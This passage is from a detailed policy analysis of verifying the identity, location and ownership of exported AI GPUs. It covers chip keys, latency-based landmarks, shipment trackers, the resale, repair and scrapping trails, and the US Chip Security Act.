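If each GPU's key is independent of the others, a diverter would have to extract 512 keys to impersonate all 512 GPUs. This gives much better protection than labels, which anyone can print by the hundred. Anyone with a stolen factory key could get around this protection by creating new identities without touching a GPU. Those identities still wouldn't match the keys recorded for the 512 GPUs in the sale, so checking them against a register would expose them if Nvidia had supplied the list of keys before the theft.

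The design is less publicly documented than a skeptical government might want. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) cites a lack of public specifications and reconstructs the system, including its attestation procedure, from scattered sources. A foreign government that did not trust Nvidia could check the signatures itself, but it would struggle to confirm that Nvidia kept no extra copies of the private keys.

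Another risk is that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a GPU's private key from its public key. Nvidia could switch future GPUs to a signature scheme that resists such attacks, but a software update can't change a key already burned into a GPU's fuses. The risk matters more for a registry, which might follow a GPU for ten years or longer, than for a cloud customer who needs to trust it for only a few hours.

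Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should aim to be *tamper-evident*, meaning that inspectors can detect interference, because making it completely tamper-proof is unrealistic. Nuclear inspectors take the same approach with seals. For a GPU, inspectors would check the signature and also examine the board for signs that someone had opened or modified it.

A chip might also be identified without a stored secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying GPUs by a hardware fingerprint, so that stealing a key would not be enough to impersonate one. In small tests, their prototype recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes measurements, including some on a B200, that check a cloud GPU's identity and model class without the maker's key or special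 access to the server.

Small tests are weak evidence of how fingerprints would perform in a registry of millions of GPUs. Suppose that two different GPUs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking the same. That chance is low enough to confirm that a GPU is the one its owner claims, since a substitute would rarely pass. But if the police seized an unlabeled GPU and compared it with a million records, they would get about 100 false matches. Keys don't have this problem, because each public key is effectively unique. Fingerprints might therefore work best as a second check on a GPU that has already been identified by its key. Somebody would also have to measure each GPU while its identity was certain, which again means before the first sale.

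## Can chip identity show where a chip is and who holds it?

If one of the 512 GPUs in the Malaysian order signs an auditor's random number correctly, the auditor knows which GPU produced the signature. The signature would be just as valid if the GPU were in Shanghai, or if the buyer had sold it to another company the day before. Timing the reply can help locate the GPU, but no comparable test shows who owns it.

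GPS can be accurate to about three meters, but Brass and Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) advises against relying on it because a GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, and civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and easy to fake. The signals also often fail to reach the inside of a data center, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Delay-based location verification relies instead on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

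### From delay to distance

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a GPU a random number and starts a clock. The signal travels some distance *d* to the GPU and the same distance back. If the reply arrives after a time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, then

2*d* ≤ *ct*, so *d* ≤ *ct*/2

Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Light is about a third slower in ordinary optical fiber, which lowers the limit to about 100 km.

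If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 750 km from Singapore, or 500 km if the signal went through fiber. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so the GPU isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. But the 500 km circle contains Singapore and part of Sumatra as well as Kuala Lumpur, so the reply doesn't show that the GPU is in Malaysia. A second server, in Kuala Lumpur, could show that it is. If that server gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the GPU is within 100 km by fiber, and the only land that close is Malaysian.

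Servers used this way are called *landmarks*. The GPU must be inside every landmark's circle, so adding landmarks can only shrink the possible area.

A quick reply proves that the GPU is near, but a nearby GPU can also seem slow to reply because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. Brass and Aarne found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart.

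The verifier also has to choose whether to calculate distance using the speed of light in fiber or in a vacuum. In an example from Brass and Aarne, a landmark in Osaka contacts a chip in Tokyo, and the signal takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At the speed of light in fiber, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is about 1,400 km, just far enough to include Shanghai. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, but Brass and Aarne expect that the vacuum limit would often fail to clear chips that are where they should be, perhaps in more than half of cases. The fiber limit clears more of these chips but assumes that nobody has a faster connection, such as a radio or laser link.

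### How signing time loosens the bound

The clock also runs while the GPU prepares its answer. If *s* is the shortest time in which the GPU could have signed, the verifier can subtract it:

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *s*)/2

Here *v* is the assumed signal speed. If the 5-millisecond reply includes at least 2 milliseconds of signing, at most 3 are left for travel, and the fiber limit falls from 500 km to 300 km. A verifier who doesn't know the signing time has to assume it could be zero. Every millisecond of uncertainty therefore adds 100 km to the fiber limit.

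No one appears to have published a measurement of how long an H100 takes to sign such a challenge. Suppose it takes 20 milliseconds, and the signal takes another 5 to travel from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and back. Without an allowance for signing time, the 25-millisecond reply would put the GPU within 2,500 km of Singapore, a circle that again includes Hainan.

How much this matters depends on geography. Even in a vacuum, a signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back. BIS could therefore set the limit for chips in Kuala Lumpur at 13 milliseconds, which would leave 8 milliseconds for signing in this example. Taipei is only about 170 km from the Chinese mainland, so the limit there would have to be just over one millisecond.

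One solution is to do the slow signing step before starting the clock. The GPU could use its signature to agree on a temporary secret with the landmark, then answer each timed challenge with a much faster calculation based on that secret. But the GPU would have to do this calculation itself, because if the CPU answered the challenges, the timing would locate the CPU instead.

Timing is a much bigger problem for hardware fingerprints. Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program takes about 2.9 seconds to run. If the running time varied by 1%, the extra 29 milliseconds would be enough for a signal to travel through fiber to a point 2,900 km away and back, which is farther than from Singapore to Hong Kong. They warn that an adversary might also speed up the program and use the time saved to hide the longer signal delay from a chip moved farther away.

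### From one reply to a location check

The unsigned working paper with the same title as Brass and Aarne's describes how a full system could operate:

1. The chip's owner opens the data center's firewall to messages from the landmarks.
2. The chip proves its identity to one landmark, which passes the chip's network address to others near its declared location.
3. Each landmark times several exchanges, typically 20, and keeps the fastest. Congestion can only slow a reply down, so the fastest exchange gives the tightest limit.
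4. The landmarks convert the times into distances and combine them.
5. The system repeats the check over hours or days, and flags the chip only if suspicious results persist.

In the fourth step, the working paper would replace the strict speed limit with a statistical estimate. The landmarks first measure the delays between one another to estimate how far signals usually travel in a given time. The estimate is meant to hold for about 95% of observed cases. It gives smaller circles than the physical limit does, but a chip with an unusually direct connection could be outside its circle.

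*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tests how precisely timing can locate a machine. Its measurements for a rented B200 used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices. One probe gave a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the stated data center and ruled out all 11 false locations in the test. For a V100, whose nearest useful probe was farther away, the precision was only 270 km. An earlier attempt with 30 landmarks couldn't distinguish a machine in Sofia from one in Reykjavik.

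However, these tests located only a server's network connection. The probes timed replies from an open port, while a separate program measured the GPU's fingerprint. The certificate combines both results, but it doesn't prove that the GPU sent the quick replies. To establish that, an inspector would need a timed reply that also identifies the GPU.

The working paper cites research in Europe that achieved a precision of about 100 km with 80 landmarks. That would be enough to show that a chip in Johor, Malaysia, was not in China, but not whether someone had moved it across the narrow strait to Singapore, which would be a reexport under US rules.

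### What exists, and what would it cost?

Avellar and Grunewald report that someone has built a "rudimentary" version of location verification for the H100, though they don't give its accuracy. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration ran on ordinary Google Cloud servers. A real system could therefore rent many of its landmark servers instead of building them.

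In December 2025, Reuters (2025) reported that Nvidia had built its own location technology. Customers install software that monitors the GPUs' condition and estimates their location from how long they take to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TechInformed's summary of the report. Nvidia planned to offer the location feature first on Blackwell GPUs and was considering it for older ones. Installation is optional, and the software can't disable a GPU remotely, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

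By late 2026, Nvidia was offering the Fleet Intelligence service, which appears to have come out of this work. It is less clear whether customers can use the location feature yet, since Avellar and Grunewald still described Nvidia as developing it in September 2026. Either way, a data center operator that wants to locate its own GPUs has a reason to install such software, while a diverter does not.

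Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The second figure, according to Transformer, assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. If the network checked a million GPUs, the landmarks would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per GPU per year. Fist and Grunewald's random-return program would cost a similar amount in total but check far fewer chips.

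Brass and Aarne had earlier estimated that a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They thought checking that chips were outside restricted countries would take several dozen landmarks at most. At $25,000 each, 36 landmarks would cost $900,000 in one year, so the earlier estimate must assume much cheaper servers. Neither estimate seems to include investigators to follow up on suspicious results, who might well cost more than the servers.

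Ansari rates the software version as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. A version that strongly resists physical tampering would need more research.

### Relayed and delayed replies

A smuggler could relay the landmark's challenge and the GPU's reply through another machine. As long as the secret key exists only inside the GPU, the challenge still has to reach that GPU, and the detour adds delay. An extracted key is a much greater danger, because a machine at the declared site could then answer for a GPU in another country.

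Smugglers can also delay the replies on purpose. This can't make a GPU in Shanghai look as if it is near Singapore, but it widens the circle in which the GPU could be. AI Frontiers notes that the circle could grow to cover the whole globe, which would itself be suspicious. A smaller delay could be harder to notice if the declared site is near a border.

Shortening the delay is harder because signals can't travel faster than light. But private lines can be faster than the public internet, so if distance is estimated from typical internet speeds, a chip could appear closer to a landmark than it is. An attacker could also take over a landmark and make it report false times.

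The proposed safeguards address different parts of the problem:

- **A maximum reply time.** If a chip takes longer than this, the system treats its location as unproven.
- **Landmarks near the declared sites.** An honest chip can then answer quickly, which leaves little room for a detour.
- **A chip registry.** The landmarks can test whether a chip is near its declared site instead of trying to find it anywhere in the world. A smuggler would also need chips registered near their real location.
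- **Landmarks run by several providers.** The working paper favors a method that stays accurate even if some landmarks give false results.
- **A tamper-proof enclosure.** Scher and Thiergart describe a box containing the AI chip and a secure processor that checks its location. An attempt to open the box could cause the chip to destroy itself.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that the enclosure would take one to two years to develop, and another year to produce in large numbers and fit to existing chips. The other safeguards could be ready sooner, but they depend more on the GPU's key staying secret.

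Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timing as the first check and sending inspectors if the result is suspicious. This seems sensible because such results have many innocent explanations. Their "high" effectiveness rating is harder to accept for the optional version, since the people it is meant to catch would not install it.

### When does silence mean something?

A GPU that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be switched off, broken, behind a firewall or in a data center kept offline for security. Some owners may refuse to connect because they don't want a foreign company or government to know where their hardware is. Brass and Aarne's proposal gives the owner a way to prove roughly where a chip is. They stress that it doesn't let regulators monitor the chip without the owner's cooperation.

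If the system is optional, a GPU's failure to respond is very weak evidence of wrongdoing, because most GPUs that don't respond may belong to honest companies that never signed up. For an A100 in an ordinary server, it is even weaker evidence, since that chip apparently can't sign a challenge at all.

A GPU's failure to respond is informative if its owner was required to connect it and the GPU is known to be able to respond. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS require chip owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. BIS could now write such a condition into its licenses for Malaysia. Owners would also have to report planned outages, sales and scrapped chips, so that the system could distinguish these from unexplained failures to respond.

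A silent GPU is also more likely to be missing the longer it stays silent. Suppose diverters have removed ten GPUs from a fleet of 1,000. If 5% of the other 990 are offline on a typical day, about 60 GPUs are silent, and only 17% of those are missing. If only 0.5% of the other 990 are still silent without an explanation after a month, about 15 GPUs are silent, and two thirds of those are missing. The 5% and 0.5% are invented, and BIS would need real data on ordinary outages before it could choose a deadline.

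The pattern of missing responses can also help identify the cause. If one GPU in a server stops responding while the other seven still respond, it has probably failed, or a technician has removed it. If all 512 GPUs in the order stop responding on the same night, the cause may be a network fault, which the operator should be able to explain and fix. If they stop responding in groups of eight over several weeks, somebody may be removing whole servers.

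When silence is very suspicious, BIS knows which company to question and which serial numbers to look for, but it still doesn't know where the GPU has gone.

### Chips in crates and trackers in shipments

The diverter may never install the GPU at the declared site. In the New York case, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers and sent them on to China. Timed replies could not have tracked the servers in transit, because a boxed GPU has no power.

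A deadline for the first reply would at least limit how long the diversion could go unnoticed. Each GPU might have to respond from its declared site within, say, 60 days of delivery. The deadline would have to allow for construction delays, because an honest buyer may receive servers before its data center has enough power. A diverter would have 60 days to sell the servers, but BIS would learn about the problem much sooner than it usually does from a criminal investigation.

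Physical trackers can cover this period. Chip companies used to have employees follow chips from the factory to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A battery-powered tracker does part of this work by reporting its position over a mobile or satellite network. According to news reports from August 2025, US authorities have hidden trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to detect diversion to China.

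| | Timed, signed reply | Tracker in a shipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it follows | A particular GPU | The box or server that contains the tracker |
| During shipping and storage | Doesn't work | Works while it has power and a signal |
| In a running data center | Works if the owner connects the GPU | Walls and metal racks may block the signal |
| Precision | Tens to hundreds of kilometers | Often a few meters with a clear GPS signal |
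| After repacking | Still identifies the GPU | Follows the server only if it is inside it |
| Duration | As long as the GPU runs | Usually limited by the battery |

A tracker taped inside a carton is thrown away with the carton if smugglers repack the servers in Malaysia. One hidden inside a server stays with it through repacking, but is left behind if someone removes the GPUs and ships only those. Smugglers can also search for trackers or block their signals. But a tracker they don't know about can lead investigators to a warehouse that appears in no document, which a timed reply can't do.

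The two methods could be combined at delivery. For example, a tracker might show that a crate reached Johor on June 3, and the GPUs listed for that crate might send valid replies from within 80 km of Johor on June 20. Nobody would have tracked the GPUs during the 17 days in between, but the replies would show that the right GPUs reached the right area, while the tracker alone would show only where the crate went.

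### The right place, but the wrong owner or user

Suppose the Malaysian buyer sells its 64 servers to another company in the same data center. The GPUs keep their keys, stay in their racks and respond to the landmarks as quickly as before. A transfer within the country can require a US license, but neither the signature nor the timing would reveal it.

A sudden change of internet provider may be a clue that the servers have a new owner. The landmarks could record which provider the replies come through, and an auditor could investigate any sudden change. But a new owner could keep the old connection, and an honest company could change providers. To establish who owns the servers, the auditor would still need the contracts, payment records and company registers.

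The owner can also keep the servers and rent them to a barred customer. A GPU in Johor gives the same reply to a location check whether a start-up in Kuala Lumpur or a Chinese military supplier is using it. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that location verification would reveal "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". This protects the privacy of honest customers, but it also means the check can't detect forbidden use. The working paper excludes remote access from its proposal.

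BIS's November rule covers some of this remote use, but BIS needs other evidence to enforce it. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record which types of chips their customers use and for how many hours, mainly for billing. For export enforcement, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much computing capacity each cloud company provides its customers. They rate these audits as moderately effective and fairly intrusive.

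An auditor could compare the landmark data with the cloud company's records. If the landmarks confirm that 512 GPUs are running in Johor but the records account for only 300, the company should be able to explain who is using the rest. A barred customer could still rent through a front company or split its work among several providers, in which case each provider's records might look normal.

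## What happens to the trail when chips are resold, repaired or scrapped?

Suppose the Malaysian company has run its 64 servers for three years and now wants newer ones. It can sell the old servers to another data center, a broker, or a refurbisher, who tests them and replaces worn parts before reselling them. GPUs that fail under warranty go back to the server maker or Nvidia. Those that fail later may go to a repair shop, someone who strips them for parts, or a recycler who shreds them. After a few years, the eight GPUs that left the factory in one server may be in eight different places.

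### The used market

Much of the trade in used chips is open and legal. In July 2026, Compute Exchange, which had dealt in reserved GPU time, launched a marketplace for used and refurbished hardware, mainly H100s and A100s, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). In October, Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* described a retired cluster of 300 racks with 9,600 A100s. The asking price was $59.7 million, or about $6,200 per GPU with the rest of the computers included.

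Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that new chip generations make old ones cheaper every 12 to 18 months, but shortages have at times raised prices instead. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, before prices fell sharply as supply recovered. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At the higher price, renting out an H100 for a full year brings in about $20,600, so a record of a working one being scrapped is worth questioning.

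Even recent chips reach the secondary market. After BIS's remote-access rule took effect in November 2026, sellers began offering thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs (Stan, 2026, *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule directly caused the surge. Two other people told CNBC that the chips had been meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Most sales within Malaysia and the other four countries now need a US license, so BIS should get better records of these resales than of earlier ones if sellers apply.

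High prices in China give owners elsewhere a reason not to apply. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that B300 servers were openly on sale there in November for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. In April, Epoch AI had assumed that smuggled chips resell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000. That is about $10,000 for each of the server's eight GPUs, compared with $6,200 on eBay.

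These figures are rough. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* put a single A100 at $20,000 to $30,000 on Chinese black-market sites in July 2025. At that price, eight of them would cost at least twice as much as James's most expensive server a year later. Prices may have fallen during that year, or the two reports may cover different kinds of seller. Some chips also move on from China. A vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sells to Russians and Iranians, according to Stan.

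### Repairs inside China

Outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years. It can't legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, so other companies repair them. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (July 2025), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, reports that about a dozen companies offered these repairs, which are legal there.

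One company had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it started on AI chips in late 2024. By mid-2025 it was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, for $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room that could hold 256 servers. Another company, which had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them, could handle up to 200 a month and charged about 10% of the GPU's original price. The work includes running software tests, repairing fans, finding faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

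At full capacity, these two companies would repair 8,400 GPUs a year. Both said they mostly repair H100s, so at least 4,200 would be H100s, which the US government banned from China before their launch. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. Even if H100s need repair every two years, the two companies' customers would have at least 8,400 of them. The A100s are weaker evidence of smuggling because Nvidia sold them in China for more than two years before the ban.

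According to TechSpot, an H100 cost $45,000 to $53,000 on the Chinese black market at the time, so the first company's repair fee was only about 3% to 6% of the price of a replacement. At those prices, owners will repair almost any chip that can be repaired. These prices suggest that using restricted products without approved support is viable, though an Nvidia spokesperson called it "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

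American officials are unlikely to see the invoice for a GPU repaired in Shenzhen. A warranty claim elsewhere is much more useful for tracing, because the server maker or Nvidia gets the broken GPU back and can compare the claimant with the recorded buyer.

### Recording a change of owner

The table compares what paper and chip keys can record at each stage. Nobody appears to use the key-based methods in this way yet.

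| Event | Paper record | Who normally checks it | What a chip key could add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resale | Invoice, packing list | Buyer and seller | A transfer signed by both, with an answer from each GPU at handover |
| Refurbishment | Test report, list of new parts | Refurbisher | Proof that the tested GPU is the one on the invoice |
| Warranty replacement | Claim and return papers | Server maker or Nvidia | The old key leaves the owner's list and a new one joins it |
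| Independent repair | Repair invoice | Customer | Answers before and after, showing whether it is the same GPU |
| Harvesting of parts | Often none | Often nobody | The same key answering from a different board |
| Destruction | Certificate listing serial numbers | The owner who paid for it | A last answer if the GPU works, then retirement of the key |

Suppose the company sells 20 of its servers, with 160 GPUs, to a second company. With a register of chip keys, the transfer could go like this:

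1. The seller lists the 160 public keys, names the buyer and signs the list with its own company key.
2. The buyer installs the servers, and the register sends each GPU a new random number to sign.
3. The buyer confirms the site and signs the same list.
4. The register checks that the seller was the recorded holder and that all the signatures are valid. It then changes the holder.

If only 152 GPUs respond, the buyer learns that a server's worth of GPUs is missing or broken, ideally before paying the last installment. The seller also has a reason to finish the process, because it stays responsible for the GPUs until the buyer signs. If the seller has gone bankrupt, the administrator who sells its assets would have to sign instead.

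*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register of this general kind, though to enforce a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Each chip would get a cryptographic identifier at the factory, and a central database would record its owners, transfers, location and declared purpose. Governments could deny firmware updates to anyone who didn't comply, which would give buyers a reason to insist on registered chips.

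The signatures prove that both companies agreed to the transfer and that the GPUs worked on the day of the handover, but a front company can sign too. Two companies could also make a sale without recording it in the register, in which case the seller would have to explain at the next inspection where the GPUs were.

### When a GPU moves to another board

Repairs can separate a GPU from its serial number. Suppose board A is damaged but its GPU works, while board B is good but its GPU is dead. A skilled technician can remove the GPU from A and solder it onto B.

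The repaired board still has B's label and probably B's stored serial number, since that number belongs to the board. But the private key is in the GPU's fuses, so the board now authenticates with A's key. The paper records would correctly show that the owner scrapped board A and repaired board B, even though the GPU listed under A is still running.

A register can handle a GPU moving between boards if it has one entry per key and treats the board as a detail that can change. The technician would add a line recording the date board A's GPU moved to board B and that B's old GPU is dead. Without that line, a check would find the wrong key on board B, which the owner should be able to explain with the repair invoice.

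Repair shops in China already salvage some valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs and modify it by hand, according to GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025). Export controls also cover loose GPUs, which are much smaller than servers and easier to ship. Fans and power components from the same boards have no cryptographic key, but they don't need tracing because they can't train a model.

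An inspector who sees a shredded board with the right serial number therefore can't assume that its GPU went through the shredder too.

### How many chips fail for innocent reasons?

A false record that a chip failed and was scrapped is hardest to spot where many chips really do fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, an operator with one million GPUs would replace about 4,500 a year.

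The original study of the University of Illinois cluster, by Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, gives the counts behind this rate. Operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days. Dividing the replacements by the total time the GPUs were in service gives

(4 + 2) / (448 × 895/365 + 608 × 146/365) = 6 / 1,342 GPU-years ≈ 0.45% a year

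Six replacements aren't many. If failures are random and independent, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.16% to 0.97%. The A100s were busy only 51% of the time on average and the H100s 41%, so GPUs that train models around the clock might fail more often. Other sources give much higher rates:

| Basis | Yearly rate | Losses per million GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, low end of range | 0.16% | 1,600 |
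| Illinois, measured | 0.45% | 4,500 |
| Illinois, high end of range | 0.97% | 9,700 |
| Fist and Grunewald's 2023 estimate for A100s in heavy use | 5% | 50,000 |
| Titan supercomputer, 2012–2019 | About 30% | 300,000 |

The Titan figure comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which cites a study of the machine's 18,688 GPUs. Those GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average, but the replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer. Titan's GPUs were also several generations older than the H100, so their rate is probably a poor guide to current chips.

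If BIS knew the failure rate was exactly 0.45%, chance would rarely change the yearly total by more than about 150, and a thousand false entries would stand out. But with a true rate anywhere between 0.16% and 0.97%, several thousand could go unnoticed. For example, 1,600 real failures and 2,900 false ones would add up to the expected 4,500. Even 4,500 false entries a year would be few compared with the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Those 4,500 chips would still be worth about $200 million at the 2025 black-market price of an H100. If BIS accepted a 5% failure rate as normal, the loophole would be about ten times larger.

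False entries are easier to spot at a single company. At the measured failure rate, two or three of the Malaysian buyer's 512 GPUs should fail each year, and only about one in 400 honest companies of that size would have eight or more failures, enough to fill a server. At the high end of the range, about one in eight would. If the million GPUs belonged to about 2,000 such companies, BIS would have about five honest ones to question each year at the measured rate, or about 250 at the high end. Better failure statistics, broken down by model and age, would make enforcement cheaper. Nvidia and the server makers could probably compile them from warranty claims.

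Too few warranty claims can also be a warning sign. At the measured failure rate, the company should have about seven failures over a three-year warranty. If it makes no claims, it may have its own spares, or the GPUs may not be there.

### Proving that a chip is gone

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes "verified decommissioning" for any AI chip that its owner declares broken or obsolete, to stop the owner from quietly reselling it. The paper compares the process to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, but doesn't specify who would verify it or how. Elsewhere it classes decommissioning as a "wicked" problem, one that needs continual adjustment rather than a single technical fix.

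A company that scraps servers typically gets a certificate of destruction from a recycler, with a list of serial numbers. The recycler writes the certificate, and the company that paid for it may be the only one to read it. This works reasonably well when the owner wants the equipment destroyed, for example to protect data on its disks, but badly if the owner and the recycler would both rather sell the GPUs.

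Chip keys could allow a fairly strict procedure for scrapping a working GPU. The GPU signs one last random number at the recycler's site, a witness watches the GPU being shredded, and its key is marked as retired in the register. Nvidia could also revoke the certificate. If the key is ever used to sign again, the destruction record was almost certainly false, unless someone had extracted the key beforehand.

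However, retiring a scrapped GPU's identity only helps if someone checks it, and a buyer in China who knows the GPU is smuggled won't. Retirement would mainly protect honest buyers, who could test a used GPU and refuse one that a recycler had supposedly destroyed.

Dead GPUs are a bigger problem because they can't sign anything to prove their identity. Four of the six GPUs replaced in the Illinois study were A100s that wouldn't start, so the GPUs with the best reason to be scrapped are often dead ones. A diverter can therefore claim that any missing GPU died and was scrapped, and BIS would need the physical GPU to check. Owners could return dead GPUs to Nvidia, which is most likely to be able to identify a chip that no longer works. Or recyclers could keep them for, say, 60 days while BIS picks some at random to examine.

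Companies also retire GPUs that still work, often thousands at a time, because newer ones are better. The cluster on eBay alone had as many A100s as a fleet of a million would lose to failure in about two years. A rule that every working GPU must sign before destruction would cover most of these retirements once the GPUs being retired are models that can sign, which A100s apparently can't.

### The work for honest resellers

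Hendrycks and colleagues would exempt sellers with a good compliance record from some licensing if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. To do that, the seller of the eBay cluster would have to list 9,600 GPUs. If scanning and checking each one took two minutes, the job would take 320 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $16,000, or about 0.03% of the asking price.

To get cryptographic signatures from ten loose H100s, a small reseller needs a compatible server and has to set up confidential computing. A refurbisher that already tests each GPU could add this step fairly cheaply, but a broker who never unpacks the goods would have to hire someone. Resellers may also object to giving a register the names of their customers and suppliers, which are often their main business secret.

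Other people's mistakes would also affect honest resellers. If an earlier technician swapped two GPUs without recording it, the current owner might be unable to sell either until the register entries were corrected. If corrections were slow, some sellers would turn to buyers who don't ask for registration, and chips that nobody meant to divert would disappear from the register. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that factories make millions of these chips a year, so the correction process would have to be automated.

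### Chips sold before a register existed

Registration at the factory does not cover chips already in use. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

One way to fill the gap is to register older chips when they next come up, such as in a resale, a warranty claim or a license application. If a fifth of the still unregistered chips came up this way each year, the register would contain about half of the older chips after three years and almost 90% after ten. The fifth is a guess, and chips that stay with one owner until they wear out might never be registered.

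It would be faster for BIS to set a deadline, such as a year, for owners outside the United States to declare their chips, with a signed answer from each chip that can sign. A diverter could still leave out the GPUs it had sent to China. The server makers' sales records would reveal some of these omissions, but not those where a later buyer had resold the GPUs without keeping records. BIS would also have to decide what to do with diverted chips whose owners had bought them in good faith. Few of these owners would come forward if BIS confiscated the chips, but registering them without questions would give diverted chips outside China a clean history.

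After the deadline, an unregistered H100 on sale in Singapore would be a reason to investigate, which it is not today. The register would have only serial numbers for A100s. Chinese prices for five-year-old A100 servers suggest that these chips will remain worth smuggling for some time.

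## Who wants chip identity required by law, and who objects?

Most owners of AI chips have no legal duty to prove which chips they have or where they are. The Chip Security Act would come closest to creating one. Members of both parties support it, and the main lobby group for American chipmakers opposes it. By December 7, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

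Later versions of the act would let the Commerce Department choose the method, so the department could carry out the law without using cryptographic keys, even though news reports often call it a chip-tracking law.

### What the act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on May 8, 2025. It would have given Commerce 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before it was exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. License holders would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering. Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the House version a week later.

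House members then loosened the requirement. A July 2025 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives offered audits and company certifications as alternatives to location pings, and an August amendment extended the deadline to a year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* tracker. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a similar but less strict text to the defense bill through the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares three versions, using passages of the March text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

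| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What they must do | Verify location | Reliably verify whether a chip has been diverted, as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
| Reports to BIS of suspected diversion | Required | Required | Commerce may require them |
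| Stronger mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
| Register of chips | Optional | Optional | Optional |

The June text lists the mechanisms that would count:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that controls, operates, repairs and disposes of them, or from another organization that Commerce considers reliable;
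- location pings through a trusted landmark server;
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as China.

The text calls the company statements "attestations", but a person signs them, not a chip.

Commerce could therefore rely on auditors who read serial numbers. If it chose pings, it would in practice also need chip identity to know which chip had responded. It could also set different rules for different regions and companies, for example by accepting statements from an American cloud company in Ireland while requiring pings from a Malaysian reseller. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

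The requirement covers reexports and in-country transfers, so it seems to apply to used chips when they change hands but not to older chips that stay with their current owners. Audits would be the obvious choice for A100s, which apparently can't sign a cryptographic challenge.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

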